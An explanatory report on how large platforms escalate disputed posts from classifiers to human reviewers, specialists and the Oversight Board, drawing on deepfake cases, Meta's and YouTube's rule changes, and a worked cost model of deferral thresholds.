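# Content moderation escalation: how platforms defer value judgments to people at scale

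## How a disputed post reaches a human reviewer

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them, hiding them or attaching a warning. On the largest platforms, software does most of this work. Software called a classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule, and a small fraction of posts go to a human reviewer, usually called a content moderator. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists or to the policy team, which writes the rules. Users can appeal, and for a few posts a body outside the company makes the final decision.

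### A faked video of a Scottish councillor

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, ordered Meta to remove a video that had been on Facebook since November 2025. The video shows a Labour Party councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do the same. She never said this, and both Meta and the Board took the video to be AI-generated. The sound does not quite match her face.

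The video was posted as part of an album. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), the album also included a second video, which showed a protester with what seems to be synthetic audio of him praising Antifa. An apparently genuine photograph showed several women, including the councillor, holding signs at an anti-far-right protest, and the post gave their names. A caption accused the councillor of tax evasion, but the user gave no evidence. Counter-protesters like her had already reported threats and online harassment for speaking up for asylum seekers.

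The councillor and one other person reported the video under Facebook's rule against bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review, so it stayed up. Both appealed, and again no person reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The other person then took the case to the Board.

Meta's specialists judged the video only when the Board raised the case, and they found no reason to remove or label it. Meta's notice on the case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), gives the reasons. Meta removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but not of adult public figures. It read the line about rape as a claim about some refugees, and the line would have broken its hateful conduct rule only if it had generalised about all or most of them. Meta also thought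 the video was meant as comedy and was therefore unlikely to deceive the public on anything important.

A majority of the Board disagreed with Meta about the hateful conduct rule because they thought the video accuses refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserves a higher bar for removal. The members also split three ways on what should have happened if the video had not been hate speech. Most would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some thought that label was too heavy and preferred a milder "AI Info" label. Others would have removed the video because the harm was grave and Meta in practice applies few labels. Both reports were about bullying, and the Board agreed with Meta that the bullying rule did not require removal.

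The Board also overturned Meta the same day in a second case, about a video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. It called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). By then the councillor's video was ten months old, and it and the album had drawn more than 5,000 views.

### The levels, and what each may decide

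The councillor's video skipped most of the usual route, which *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes in general terms. The report, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

Before a post appears, automated systems compare it with databases of material already known to break the rules and block copies. These copies need no new judgment because the material was judged before it entered the database. Classifiers assess new material and give each result a confidence score. The platform sets thresholds that determine whether software removes the post, leaves it alone or sends it to a person. Posts awaiting review often stay visible, though the platform may show them to fewer people.

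How much software decides alone depends heavily on the rule. Ofcom cites Pinterest's figures for the last quarter of 2022, when fully automated tools accounted for 99% of the posts it took down as spam and 3% of those it took down for self-harm and harmful behaviour. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar division by design, in which software acts where a violation is highly likely so that reviewers can focus on posts whose context and nuance call for expertise.

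User reports are the other source of suspicion. Reporting a post only requests a decision, and the user normally has to pick the rule at issue from a list. Reports from some sources carry more weight. Meta works with "Trusted Partners", independent organisations that flag emerging risks, and one reason it gave for not removing the councillor's video as misinformation was that no Trusted Partner had flagged it as false and likely to contribute to imminent harm. The councillor could say that the video was false, and she was in a good position to know, but her report did not count as a Trusted Partner's flag.

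Reported and suspect posts then enter a review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a reviewer. A post's place in the queue determines whether anyone will look at it, but not whether it breaks a rule. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate a rule. A video with about 5,000 views would presumably have ranked low on speed.

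Ofcom wrote in 2023 that companies generally design their processes so that, at a minimum, any item a user reports gets a review. That is hard to reconcile with the councillor's case unless an automatic check counts as a review, as it apparently can at Meta. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* concerns another video from November 2025, which 209 users reported over three weeks. Meta's systems sent one of those reports for review, which consisted of an automated decision to leave the video up.

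A reviewer may remove a post or leave it up, and a removal can bring a penalty for the account, such as a temporary ban on posting. Reviewers apply internal guidelines that they have no power to change. These guidelines are more detailed than the public rules, and companies often keep them private. Meta's *How review teams work* uses bullying as its example of a post that software may be unable to settle, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Such a post is supposed to go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it to experts on the Global Operations or Content Policy teams. In the councillor's case, both people had reported bullying.

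Specialists decide how an existing rule applies to a post when reviewers can't. The policy team can do this too, and it can also rewrite the rule. Posts usually reach the specialists from reviewers, but the councillor's video came to Meta's specialists from the Board, the last stage of the process. The first people at Meta to judge it were therefore among the company's most expert.

People whose posts are removed can normally appeal to the company for another review, and some services also allow appeals from people whose reports led to no action. After Meta's own appeals process, a case can go to the Oversight Board, which can order Meta to remove or restore the post under review. The Board can only recommend changes to the rules. Meta must respond to a recommendation within 60 days but may decline it. The Board's two rulings of 17 September came with nine recommendations.

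### Deferral and escalation

Deferral here means that an automated system leaves a decision to a person. Escalation means passing a case to a higher level, whether from software to a reviewer or from a reviewer to a specialist or the policy team. A classifier that sends a doubtful post to a reviewer does both, but a reviewer who asks the policy team for a ruling only escalates, because a person already had the case.

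Computer scientists have a theory of the first kind of hand-over, called learning to defer, which covers when a program should decide a case itself and when it should leave it to an expert. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) applies this theory to platforms. In its model, the software classifies each new post as one to keep or remove and decides whether to queue it for human review. When a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses which waiting post to assign them.

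A post waiting for human review is either visible or hidden in the meantime, so the software makes a provisional decision even when it defers to a reviewer. That decision stands until someone reaches the post, and if the queue is long enough, it is in effect final. Ofcom describes the trade-off in leaving suspect posts up, which protects people whose posts turn out to be harmless but lets harmful posts gather viewers.

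Reviewers see only the posts that the software sends to the queue, and the software is then trained on their decisions. If it wrongly keeps some kind of post out of the queue, no reviewer labels posts of that kind, so the error can persist. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling. An appeal should be one way to get such a post reviewed, but in the councillor's case the appeals were subject to the same prioritisation as the reports.

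### Why these are value judgments

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer who looks at a post observes its true cost, meaning how harmful or harmless it really is. This simplification is reasonable for a paper about queues and may be nearly right for spam. It fits the councillor's video badly, because the people who examined it most closely saw the same material and still disagreed.

Meta and the Board agreed on most of the facts, including that the video was synthetic and that the councillor had not spoken the words. They disagreed about whether a sentence about refugees who rape condemns refugees in general, whether political speech should get extra room, and how much risk of deception justifies a label. Some of this could be tested by showing the video to a sample of Facebook users and counting how many believed it. The result would bear on Meta's view that the video was comedy and the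 Board's view that the portrayal was realistic, but people would still have to judge how many deceived viewers are too many.

Platforms try to leave value judgments to the people who write the rules, so that reviewers only have to check whether a post fits a definition. For many posts, such as nude photographs, they get close. But Meta's specialists and the Board applied the same written rule to this video and reached opposite conclusions. The rule forbids attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, and its wording did not settle whether the video was one. Somebody had to choose a reading, and it is hard to see how to do that without some view about whether it is worse to leave up a smear against refugees or to remove a crude piece of political speech.

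Meta describes its reviewers as making "difficult, often nuanced judgment calls". It gives the example of racial slurs, which one person uses as an insult and another as self-empowerment. Ofcom observes that "harmful" is open to several interpretations, partly because users differ in what they perceive as harm and how much of it they will tolerate.

Moderation is a precedent for other AI systems that refer moral questions to people. Their designers must decide when the system should ask, what it does while it waits, who answers, and who can overrule the answer, and platforms have already had to settle these questions in working systems. Lykouris and Weng suggest that their results apply to other work where software handles most cases and human time is scarce, and they mention insurance claims as an example of such automation. But a platform mostly asks its reviewers one narrow question, whether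 a post may stay, while an AI system doing open-ended work could raise questions of almost any kind.

### How little of it people can see

In the spring of 2023, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, so a reviewer working 160 hours a month would have had to judge about seven posts every second to keep up. Even at a fast pace of half a minute per post, the whole workforce could have read only roughly 290 million posts a month, or about one in 200. Software alone therefore handled nearly all posts, mostly by leaving them up.

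The true ratio was probably worse, because Facebook would have shared its reviewers with Instagram. Meta's *people behind our review teams* (2022) also reports over 15,000 reviewers, employed by partner companies, and describes them as working across Meta's technologies.

But most of those 60 billion posts don't need checking, so a fairer comparison might count only the ones that gave some cause for suspicion. Ofcom quotes a disclosure by the Oversight Board that by late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day, or some 3 billion a month. The same 290 million reviews would cover about a tenth of them, so even among posts the system had singled out, most would not have been reviewed by a person.

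Current worldwide numbers are harder to find. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. Drawing on Meta's latest report, Social Media Today puts the company's EU moderation staff at about 5,900, down from about 7,700 in March 2026. These regional counts are not directly comparable with the 15,000. The EU staff shrank by nearly a quarter in the year Meta began to deploy what its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

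### From volunteers to an industry

Early internet forums had none of these systems. The people who ran a forum chose trusted members to keep order and let them delete posts and ban users. On a small forum, these members could read everything. This model is still used on Reddit, where volunteers enforce the rules of their own communities and the company's employees can step in when a post breaks sitewide rules.

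As commercial platforms filled with photographs and video from strangers, they began to pay people to review posts, usually through contractors and often in countries where wages were low. The scholar Sarah T. Roberts named this work commercial content moderation when few users knew that anyone was doing it. Facebook's reviewer workforce grew very fast once the public noticed. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) put the number of reviewers at 7,500 in July of that year, including employees, contractors and staff of partner companies. By December, Facebook (2018) reported about 15,000. By early 2022, the partner companies' reviewers worked at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages.

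Robyn Caplan, in a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, called this the "industrial" approach. She contrasted it with the "artisanal" moderation of smaller companies, where a few employees discuss cases one by one, and the "community-reliant" moderation of Reddit and Wikipedia. In an industrial operation, one group makes the rules and another applies them, often at a different company and on a different continent. Fifteen thousand reviewers can't settle a hard post by talking it over as a small team can, so the policy team has to give them its judgments about refugees, satire or public figures in writing.

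## Writing rules that reviewers can apply, and changing them

### From gut feeling to a rulebook

Facebook's first guidance for reviewers filled about a page. It listed things to delete, including "Hitler and naked people", without giving reasons. Charlotte Willner, who reviewed posts in the early years, recalled that most of her training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down." Her husband Dave later wrote most of the company's first detailed rulebook. Both told the story to the legal scholar Kate Klonick, whose paper *The New Governors* (2018) describes the change as a move from standards to rules, terms from legal theory.

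A standard restates a purpose, as in "don't drive too fast". A rule fixes something that anyone can observe, such as a limit of 65 miles per hour. People who share the purpose can apply a standard sensibly to a case that nobody foresaw, but they can also apply it arbitrarily, and they may disagree about what it means. A rule is cheap to apply and leaves little room for whim. The price is that it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. (Facebook calls its public rulebook the Community Standards, but much of it consists of rules in this sense.)

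Dave Willner objected to standards because reviewers wouldn't agree on how to apply them. If you told forty college students to delete all racist speech, he said, they would disagree about what was racist. In his 2009 draft of roughly 15,000 words, he tried to avoid every term that depended on a reviewer's feelings or values. For example, he said a company can't tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes, but it can tell them to delete photos with orange hats.

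His colleague Jud Hoffman did the same for threats. Hoffman's team picked four details (time, place, method and target), and reviewers removed any post that gave three of them. In a leaked manual from oDesk, a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook, a threat to stab a named woman at a frat party is an example of a credible threat, while a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve is an example of one that isn't credible, although it arguably gives a time, a method and a target. The second example is correctly excluded only because the manual also requires that a threat not be impossible to carry out, and reviewers already need a little judgment to apply that condition.

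YouTube's rules also grew longer. In mid-2006 a team of ten worked from a one-page list of bullet points, and by the autumn the list had become a six-page booklet. By 2011 users were uploading 48 hours of video every minute, contractors had joined the work, and reviewers used a booklet that the company kept revising. Many of the new rules were exceptions to older ones. In 2007, for instance, YouTube took down an untitled video of a beating and then learned that the victim was an Egyptian protester. It restored the video and wrote another exception to its ban on violence.

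### One rule, from value to instruction

*Hateful Conduct*, Meta's current public rule on attacks against groups, starts from a value. Meta believes people speak and connect more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. A reviewer can't observe that in a post, so Meta specifies that an attack must target people, not concepts or institutions, for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Meta sorts attacks into two tiers by severity. Migrants and refugees are protected only from the first tier, which includes comparing people to animals and calling them sexual predators or violent criminals.

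Reviewers also have guidance that the public can't read. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) describes the part that deals with attacks on only some members of a group. Together with the public text, it gives a reviewer who is looking at a post about migrants roughly this series of questions:

1. Does the post attack people? If it only attacks a policy or an idea, leave it up.
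2. Does it attack them as migrants? If it attacks them for their race or religion instead, both tiers apply.
3. Is the attack on the Tier 1 list? If it is a lesser insult, leave it up.
4. Does it target more than half of the group? If the post has a word like "most" or "all", go on. If it has a word like "some", or if the reviewer can't tell, leave it up.
5. Is the author condemning, reporting or satirising the attack? If so, leave it up. Otherwise remove it.

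In the weeks before the European elections of June 2024, a German Facebook page posted an apparently AI-generated picture of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with the message that people should stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". The post clearly meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth because it contains no quantifier. Meta left it up, reasoning that the author might have meant all, most or some migrants.

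A majority of the Board overturned that decision in April 2025. They thought a sentence about immigrants without the word "some" describes immigrants in general. A minority thought the post did not imply this, and pointed out that it cited a parliamentary article about foreign suspects in gang rapes. Meta's specialists faced the same question in the case of the Scottish councillor's video and gave the same answer.

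The rule probably gets the German post wrong, judged by the value at the top of Meta's text. An immigrant who reads the post is unlikely to feel much less attacked because the author left out the word "most". A hostile author who knows the rule can also word an attack to comply with it. Meta confirms in its reply to the Board, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), that a Tier 1 attack on "lots of" a group may stay up. An author can also say that every migrant is a thief without breaking the rule, because theft is not a Tier 1 crime.

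The Board asked Meta to reverse the default, so that Meta would remove an unqualified attack unless its author clearly meant less than half of the group. Meta refused, saying this would restrict legitimate speech and place an undue expectation on users to explain themselves, which was also the minority's worry. People who complain about a group often leave out the quantifier, so either default would decide many cases. Reviewers don't have to weigh insults to migrants against room for political argument because the policy team already did so when it chose the default.

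Slur lists work in a similar way. The Board's decision also covered a Polish party's meme that used the word "murzyn", an old term for a Black person. Meta had considered adding the word to its Polish slur list in 2023 but left it off, partly because it resembles other words and a ban might remove harmless posts. The Board's majority considered the word a slur and ordered Meta to remove the meme, but noted that Meta's rules would have allowed the same meme without the word. After the ruling, Meta began its process for designating slurs, in which regional staff study how people use a word. Meta audits its slur lists once a year, with extra rounds for elections and crises.

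A list can also lead a platform to remove posts that its rules allow, because spotting a listed word is much easier than working out who is using it about whom. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) mentions a drag artist whose video Meta removed because it contained a banned slur. The artist was using the word self-referentially, which Meta expressly allows.

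### The case for fixed rules and the case against

The best evidence for fixed rules in Klonick's study comes from an accident at Facebook around 2010. The company was training reviewers in India to recognise sexual images, and it gave one group a list of observable features that still ended with an instruction from the old standard to take down anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman said, wrong decisions spiked, and the group was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. These reviewers were presumably following their instructions in good faith, but the last instruction relied on their own sense of what is indecent, which differed from that of the people in California who had written it.

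This is the main argument for rules in an industrial operation. Sasha Rosse, who helped to train the first team in Hyderabad, wanted parameters clear enough to teach the job to someone who had never left a village in the Amazon. Klonick cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which judges and, to a lesser degree, lawyers largely agreed on legal problems designed to provoke political bias, while law students and the general public followed their politics. She concludes that training can teach people to apply rules neutrally. That may be right, but judges have years of legal education and practice, so their performance is weak evidence of how a newly trained reviewer at a call centre would do. Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong, as they would be if they applied Meta's default perfectly and left the German post up.

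The case against fixed rules is that the facts that matter are often missing from the post. Hoffman said Facebook couldn't simply ban the most notorious racial slur in English, because so much depended on context. Bullying was even harder to judge, because it is usually defined by a difference in power and a history between two people, and a reviewer can see neither. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure people were gaming this rule, and he still didn't know whether it had been the right decision.

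Fixed rules also accumulate. Facebook's internal rulebook had passed eighty pages by the time Klonick wrote, and some of its rules are hard to connect with any value. The oDesk manual, for example, allows a photo of a crushed head as long as no insides are showing.

More recent examples come from the training material Meta gave its reviewers in January 2025, which The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) made public. Meta told reviewers to allow "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up". The Intercept finds such pairs convoluted. Some make sense once you know that migrants have no Tier 2 protection. Others don't, such as the instruction to allow a post calling all Japanese people Yakuza but remove one calling all Black people drug dealers. It is difficult to see how a reviewer could use those two answers to decide a third case.

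Platforms with thousands of reviewers probably can't rely mainly on "I know it when I see it" standards, and the companies that tried them gave them up. How much judgment to keep, and who should exercise it, is still an open question. Meta keeps some judgment for exceptions, where reviewers have to recognise satire or condemnation, and some for rules that it enforces only with additional context. Ordinary reviewers may not apply those rules.

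### How a change reaches reviewers and software

Changing a rule takes several steps, and a platform need not start with the public text. Klonick found that internal guidelines change much more often than public ones. Two successive versions of the oDesk manual each begin with a list of changes since the previous one. Reviewers then have to learn the new version, largely from examples. In Meta's January 2025 material, the examples were invented posts marked "Allow" or "Remove".

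A mistake in an example can therefore become the rule in practice. One post marked "Allow" put a slur for transgender people beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published it, a Meta spokesman said the company had meant it as an example of what reviewers should remove. Any reviewers who had learned from the example would have made the same wrong decision.

Software learns a rule change more slowly than reviewers do, because it learns from their past decisions. Engineers train a classifier on old posts and the decisions reviewers made on them, and it finds patterns associated with removal. Reviewers made those decisions under the rules in force at the time. Suppose a platform retrains its classifier every month on the previous twelve months of decisions, with the same number from each month. A month after a rule changes, eleven-twelfths of the examples still follow the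 old rule, and the last of them drop out only after a year.

Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because it spares only posts with borderline scores. A post saying "I hate" followed by the name of a religious group clearly broke Meta's rule until January 2025, so a classifier trained on the old decisions would tend to give it a high score. The direct remedy is to relabel the old examples under the new rule before retraining. If reviewers recorded only that a post was hate speech, and not which clause it broke, somebody has to read it again. And where software removes a kind of post without sending it to reviewers, they make no new decisions that could correct the software, which is the selective sampling problem that Lykouris and Weng describe.

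When a rule is relaxed, software that hasn't been updated can go on removing posts that reviewers would now leave up, and some authors will appeal and win. If a rule becomes stricter, the classifier can miss newly banned posts because it was trained on hardly any examples of them. A platform that has to act quickly can switch a classifier off. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions turning off automated systems that made too many mistakes while staff improved them.

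Penalties also remain in place after the rules behind them change. In December 2025, eleven months after a major rewrite of its rules, Meta was still reviewing banned accounts to avoid acting on "policies that no longer exist", according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

Retraining reviewers also affects measurements of prevalence, the estimated share of content views that fall on rule-breaking posts. Platforms estimate prevalence by having people label a sample, so if those people learn to label differently, the estimate changes even when users see the same content. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which the company attributed largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows.

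In March 2026 Meta announced a change that will need this sort of relabelling. It was simplifying its definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and moving its rules on violence-inducing conspiracy networks into its general policy on violence and incitement. It would now remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the post also contained signs of a threat. Reviewers will therefore look less at which movement a post supports and more at whether the post contains a threat. An old label recording that a post promoted QAnon is of little help because it doesn't record whether the post threatened anyone.

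### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and deleted much of it. Users could now say they hated people of a given race or religion, call homosexual or transgender people mentally ill, and argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. Meta also dropped its bans on saying that a group doesn't exist and on blaming a group for the coronavirus. It kept its bans on slurs, Holocaust denial and comparing people to animals.

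In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) lists the lines Meta deleted and notes that Meta also removed its statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The list wrongly includes the comparison of Black people to farm equipment among the things Meta now allows. Meta moved that line into its ban on harmful stereotypes.

Some of the permissions Meta added to its public rules in January were already in its internal guidance. The Oversight Board notes, in its decision on two videos about transgender people, that this guidance allowed calls to exclude people from sports and bathrooms by gender. Nothing changed on this point for reviewers who knew the guidance.

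Deccan Herald's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's sprint to remake Meta for the Trump era*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes how Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and no more than a dozen advisers made the change in six weeks. They began after he visited President-elect Donald Trump in Florida at Thanksgiving. Meta normally takes months over such a change and asks employees and outside groups for comment. This time most of the policy division had no chance to comment, and two employees described some of the resulting training material as confusing and contradictory.

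In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the changes as a return to free expression after years in which governments and "legacy media" had pushed for more censorship. Joel Kaplan, Meta's new policy chief, said people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress, and complained that the company's systems had become too complicated to enforce. Zuckerberg denied that he was appeasing the incoming administration, though he said the election had let him take a "cultural pulse".

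The free-speech group FIRE said Meta's changes closely followed its recommendations. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes many mistakes, but later found the rewritten hate policy concerning. Klonick told The Intercept that drawing these lines had always been political and that it was "a farce and a lie" to call the new lines more neutral.

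The Oversight Board objected that Meta had acted hastily and had published no assessment of the risks to human rights. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and had considered that other policies and user reports would still deal with harmful posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, a forecast based on Meta's announcement before any figures were available.

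The critics and the supporters were partly talking about different changes. In January, Meta changed what the rule forbids and cut back the software that looks for breaches of its less serious rules, which it would now enforce mainly when someone reported a post. Someone could agree with EFF that the old software removed too many innocent posts and still want the old rule.

### Three ways to make fewer mistakes

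The first figures came in May 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook had removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since the last quarter of 2024, but Engadget noted that the company didn't explain its calculation. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the claimed reduction to more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

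The third figure, in December, measured precision, the share of removed posts that did break the rules. Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, worldwide. The Facebook figure is easy to misread as a fall of 90%. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, these rates left more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook in one quarter and 16.2 million on Instagram.

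A "mistake" in all these claims is a wrong removal. A harmful post that stays up doesn't count as one. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts and that 150 of these removals are wrong. It can halve its mistakes in any of these ways:

| | Posts removed | Wrong removals | Precision | What now stays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 150 | 85% | |
| Better judgment | 925 | 75 | 92% | 75 harmless posts |
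| Fewer removals | 500 | 75 | 85% | 75 harmless posts and 425 that break the rule |
| Looser rule | 500 | 75 | 85% | 75 harmless posts and 425 that used to break the rule |

In the last row, the policy team has deleted clauses that accounted for half of all removals. The last two rows have the same effect on what users see, but not on the statistics. If the platform removes less without changing the rule, prevalence should go up. If it loosens the rule, the 425 posts no longer count as rule-breaking, and prevalence can hold steady or fall. A looser rule can also raise the number of mistakes for a while, because software that still applies the deleted clauses is wrong each time it does so.

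Meta did some of all three. It gave some classifiers additional signals, which should improve judgment. It raised thresholds, required several layers of review before some removals and switched systems off, all of which reduce removals. It had also loosened its rule on hateful conduct. Critics such as the digital rights group SMEX, as well as Social Media Today, attributed the fall in mistakes to reduced enforcement.

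Meta's own numbers give that criticism considerable support. The company estimated that between one and two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. A year later it was about one in ten. If the true starting point was two in ten, better precision would have halved the mistakes, and a 75% fall in mistakes would also require half as many removals. If it was one in ten, precision hardly improved and nearly the whole fall came from removing less. This comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States and the later precision figure covers the whole world, and American precision may have improved more.

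The prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. It rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Meta then revised its guidance to reviewers. By the end of 2025, prevalence had more than doubled to 0.15–0.16%, but reviewers had received new training in the meantime, so it isn't clear how much of the rise users would have noticed.

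Hateful conduct is harder to judge, because Meta changed the rule and its enforcement in the same quarter. Meta lists no rise in the prevalence of hateful conduct, but posts that would have broken the old rule could have become more common without raising a figure measured under the looser one. To separate the effects of the two changes, Meta could have the same reviewers judge one sample of posts twice, once under the December 2024 rules and once under their replacements.

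### YouTube's half-a-video exception

YouTube had long allowed some rule-breaking videos to stay up for their educational, documentary, scientific or artistic merit. On 18 December 2024 it loosened this exception for videos in the public interest, without announcing the change or altering its main rules. Reviewers had previously removed such a video if a quarter of it broke the rules, and the new limit was half. The New York Times saw the training material and reported the change in June 2025, in an article The Star ran as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

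YouTube also told reviewers to lean against restricting a video when its "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk". Reviewers in doubt were to take the video to a superior instead of removing it. The material counted a video as in the public interest if it discussed elections, movements, race, gender, sexuality, immigration or several other subjects. This list is so broad that almost any hateful video would probably discuss at least one of them.

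The new instruction combines a rule with a standard, which Klonick treats as distinct. The half-a-video threshold is a fixed rule, like a speed limit. Whether free expression outweighs harm is a very open standard, which YouTube tried to clarify with examples of its own decisions. In one, YouTube left up a video that wrongly claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes, because the video covered recent news about the US health secretary and its creator never explicitly advised against vaccination.

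Another was a South Korean video, more than three hours long, in which a commentator imagined the country's former president lying face up under a guillotine. YouTube judged the risk of harm low because an execution by guillotine was "not feasible". Facebook's old test for threats had needed the same exception for threats that were not feasible.

Because the instruction sets the limit at half of a video's length, a long podcast can carry much more forbidden material than a short clip. Ten minutes of abuse is over the limit in a fifteen-minute video, while a three-hour video could contain up to an hour and a half of it. Nothing suggests that abuse does less harm when it is surrounded by harmless talk. However, the threshold keeps hours of political discussion from being removed over one bad remark. YouTube had removed recordings of local council meetings during the pandemic for medical misinformation,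 and the new exception seems well suited to preventing such removals.

Nicole Bell, a YouTube spokeswoman, said that the definition of public interest was always evolving and that YouTube still aimed to protect free expression while limiting egregious harm. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, saw the loosening across platforms as a way to save money on moderation and profit from keeping more content online. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, up 22% from a year earlier. The increase doesn't refute Ahmed, since the number of such videos may have grown faster.

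YouTube updated its public guidelines about a year after it changed the reviewers' instructions. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, records that on 4 December 2025 YouTube added public-interest content to the exceptions in several policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation. YouTube's examples were parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions, a much narrower range than the subjects in the training material.

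## Choosing which posts a person sees

A policy team can write careful exceptions for satire or the public interest, but reviewers apply them only to the posts that software sends to the review queue. Platforms usually pick those posts by setting two thresholds on the classifier's score, one for removal and one for leaving a post up, and sending reviewers the posts that score in between.

### Where the two thresholds come from

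Suppose a classifier accurately estimates the chance p that a post breaks the rules, so that about 70 of every 100 posts scoring 0.7 do break a rule. Suppose also that leaving up a bad post and removing a good one each count as a loss of 1. The expected loss is then p if the post stays up and 1 − p if it is removed. Software picks the option with the smaller expected loss, so an automatic decision has an expected loss of min(p, 1 − p). This is 0.05 for a post scoring 0.95 and 0.5 for a post scoring 0.5, where choosing at random would do equally well.

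If a review adds a loss of 0.1 and the reviewer is always right, deferring a post has a loss of 0.1 whatever its score p. Deferral has the lower expected loss when min(p, 1 − p) is more than 0.1, so the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, and posts scoring between them go to review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on a tenth of posts, deferral costs 0.2 (0.1 for the review plus 0.1 for the expected error), and the band shrinks to 0.2–0.8. The last column below gives the average cost per post if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without reviewers, that average would be 0.25.

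| Reviewer error | Cost of deferral | Scores worth deferring | Average cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.24 |
| 40% or more | 0.5 or more | none | 0.25 |

Reviewers who are right 70% of the time do far better than a coin, yet they save the platform only 0.01 per post, a sixteenth of what perfect reviewers save. Noisy judges make deferral worth less, and the drop is steep because each deferred post benefits less and fewer posts are worth deferring. (Real scores bunch near zero, so the real averages would be much lower.)

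The table is based on the assumption that reviewers err equally often on every post. They probably err most on posts that are also hard for the classifier, such as bullying between people whose history neither the reviewers nor the classifier can see. Deferral may then help little in the middle of the band, where the two-threshold rule is supposed to make it help most.

The thresholds also move when one error is worse than the other. If leaving up a credible threat has a weight of 5 and wrongly removing a joke has a weight of 1, a perfect reviewer is worth calling from p = 0.02 upwards, while the upper threshold stays at 0.9. Somebody has to decide that a missed threat is five times as bad as a wrongly removed joke, and that is a value judgment even though it is entered as a number in a software setting.

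### How Meta ranks the queue

A platform can use two thresholds to select posts for review, but when it has too few reviewers, it must also decide which posts to review first. Meta ranks them by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, and counts harm offline as well as online. Meta says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of these were minor or plainly harmless, and the reviewers' decisions did little to improve the software.

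Lykouris and Weng summarise two technical papers on how Meta's system works. There are several queues, and when a reviewer becomes free, software first picks one that suits their language and skills, then hands them the post at the top. Besides keeping or removing the post, the reviewer can move it to another queue or put it back. One of the papers ranks posts by their "integrity value":

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity

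In an invented example with the constant set to 100, a post with a severity of 1 and 5,000 expected views scores 5,100. A post with a severity of 10 and 600 expected views scores 7,000 and is reviewed first. A cruel post about a schoolgirl, also with a severity of 10 but only 30 expected views, scores 1,300 and is reviewed last, though she may suffer more than anyone who sees the other two.

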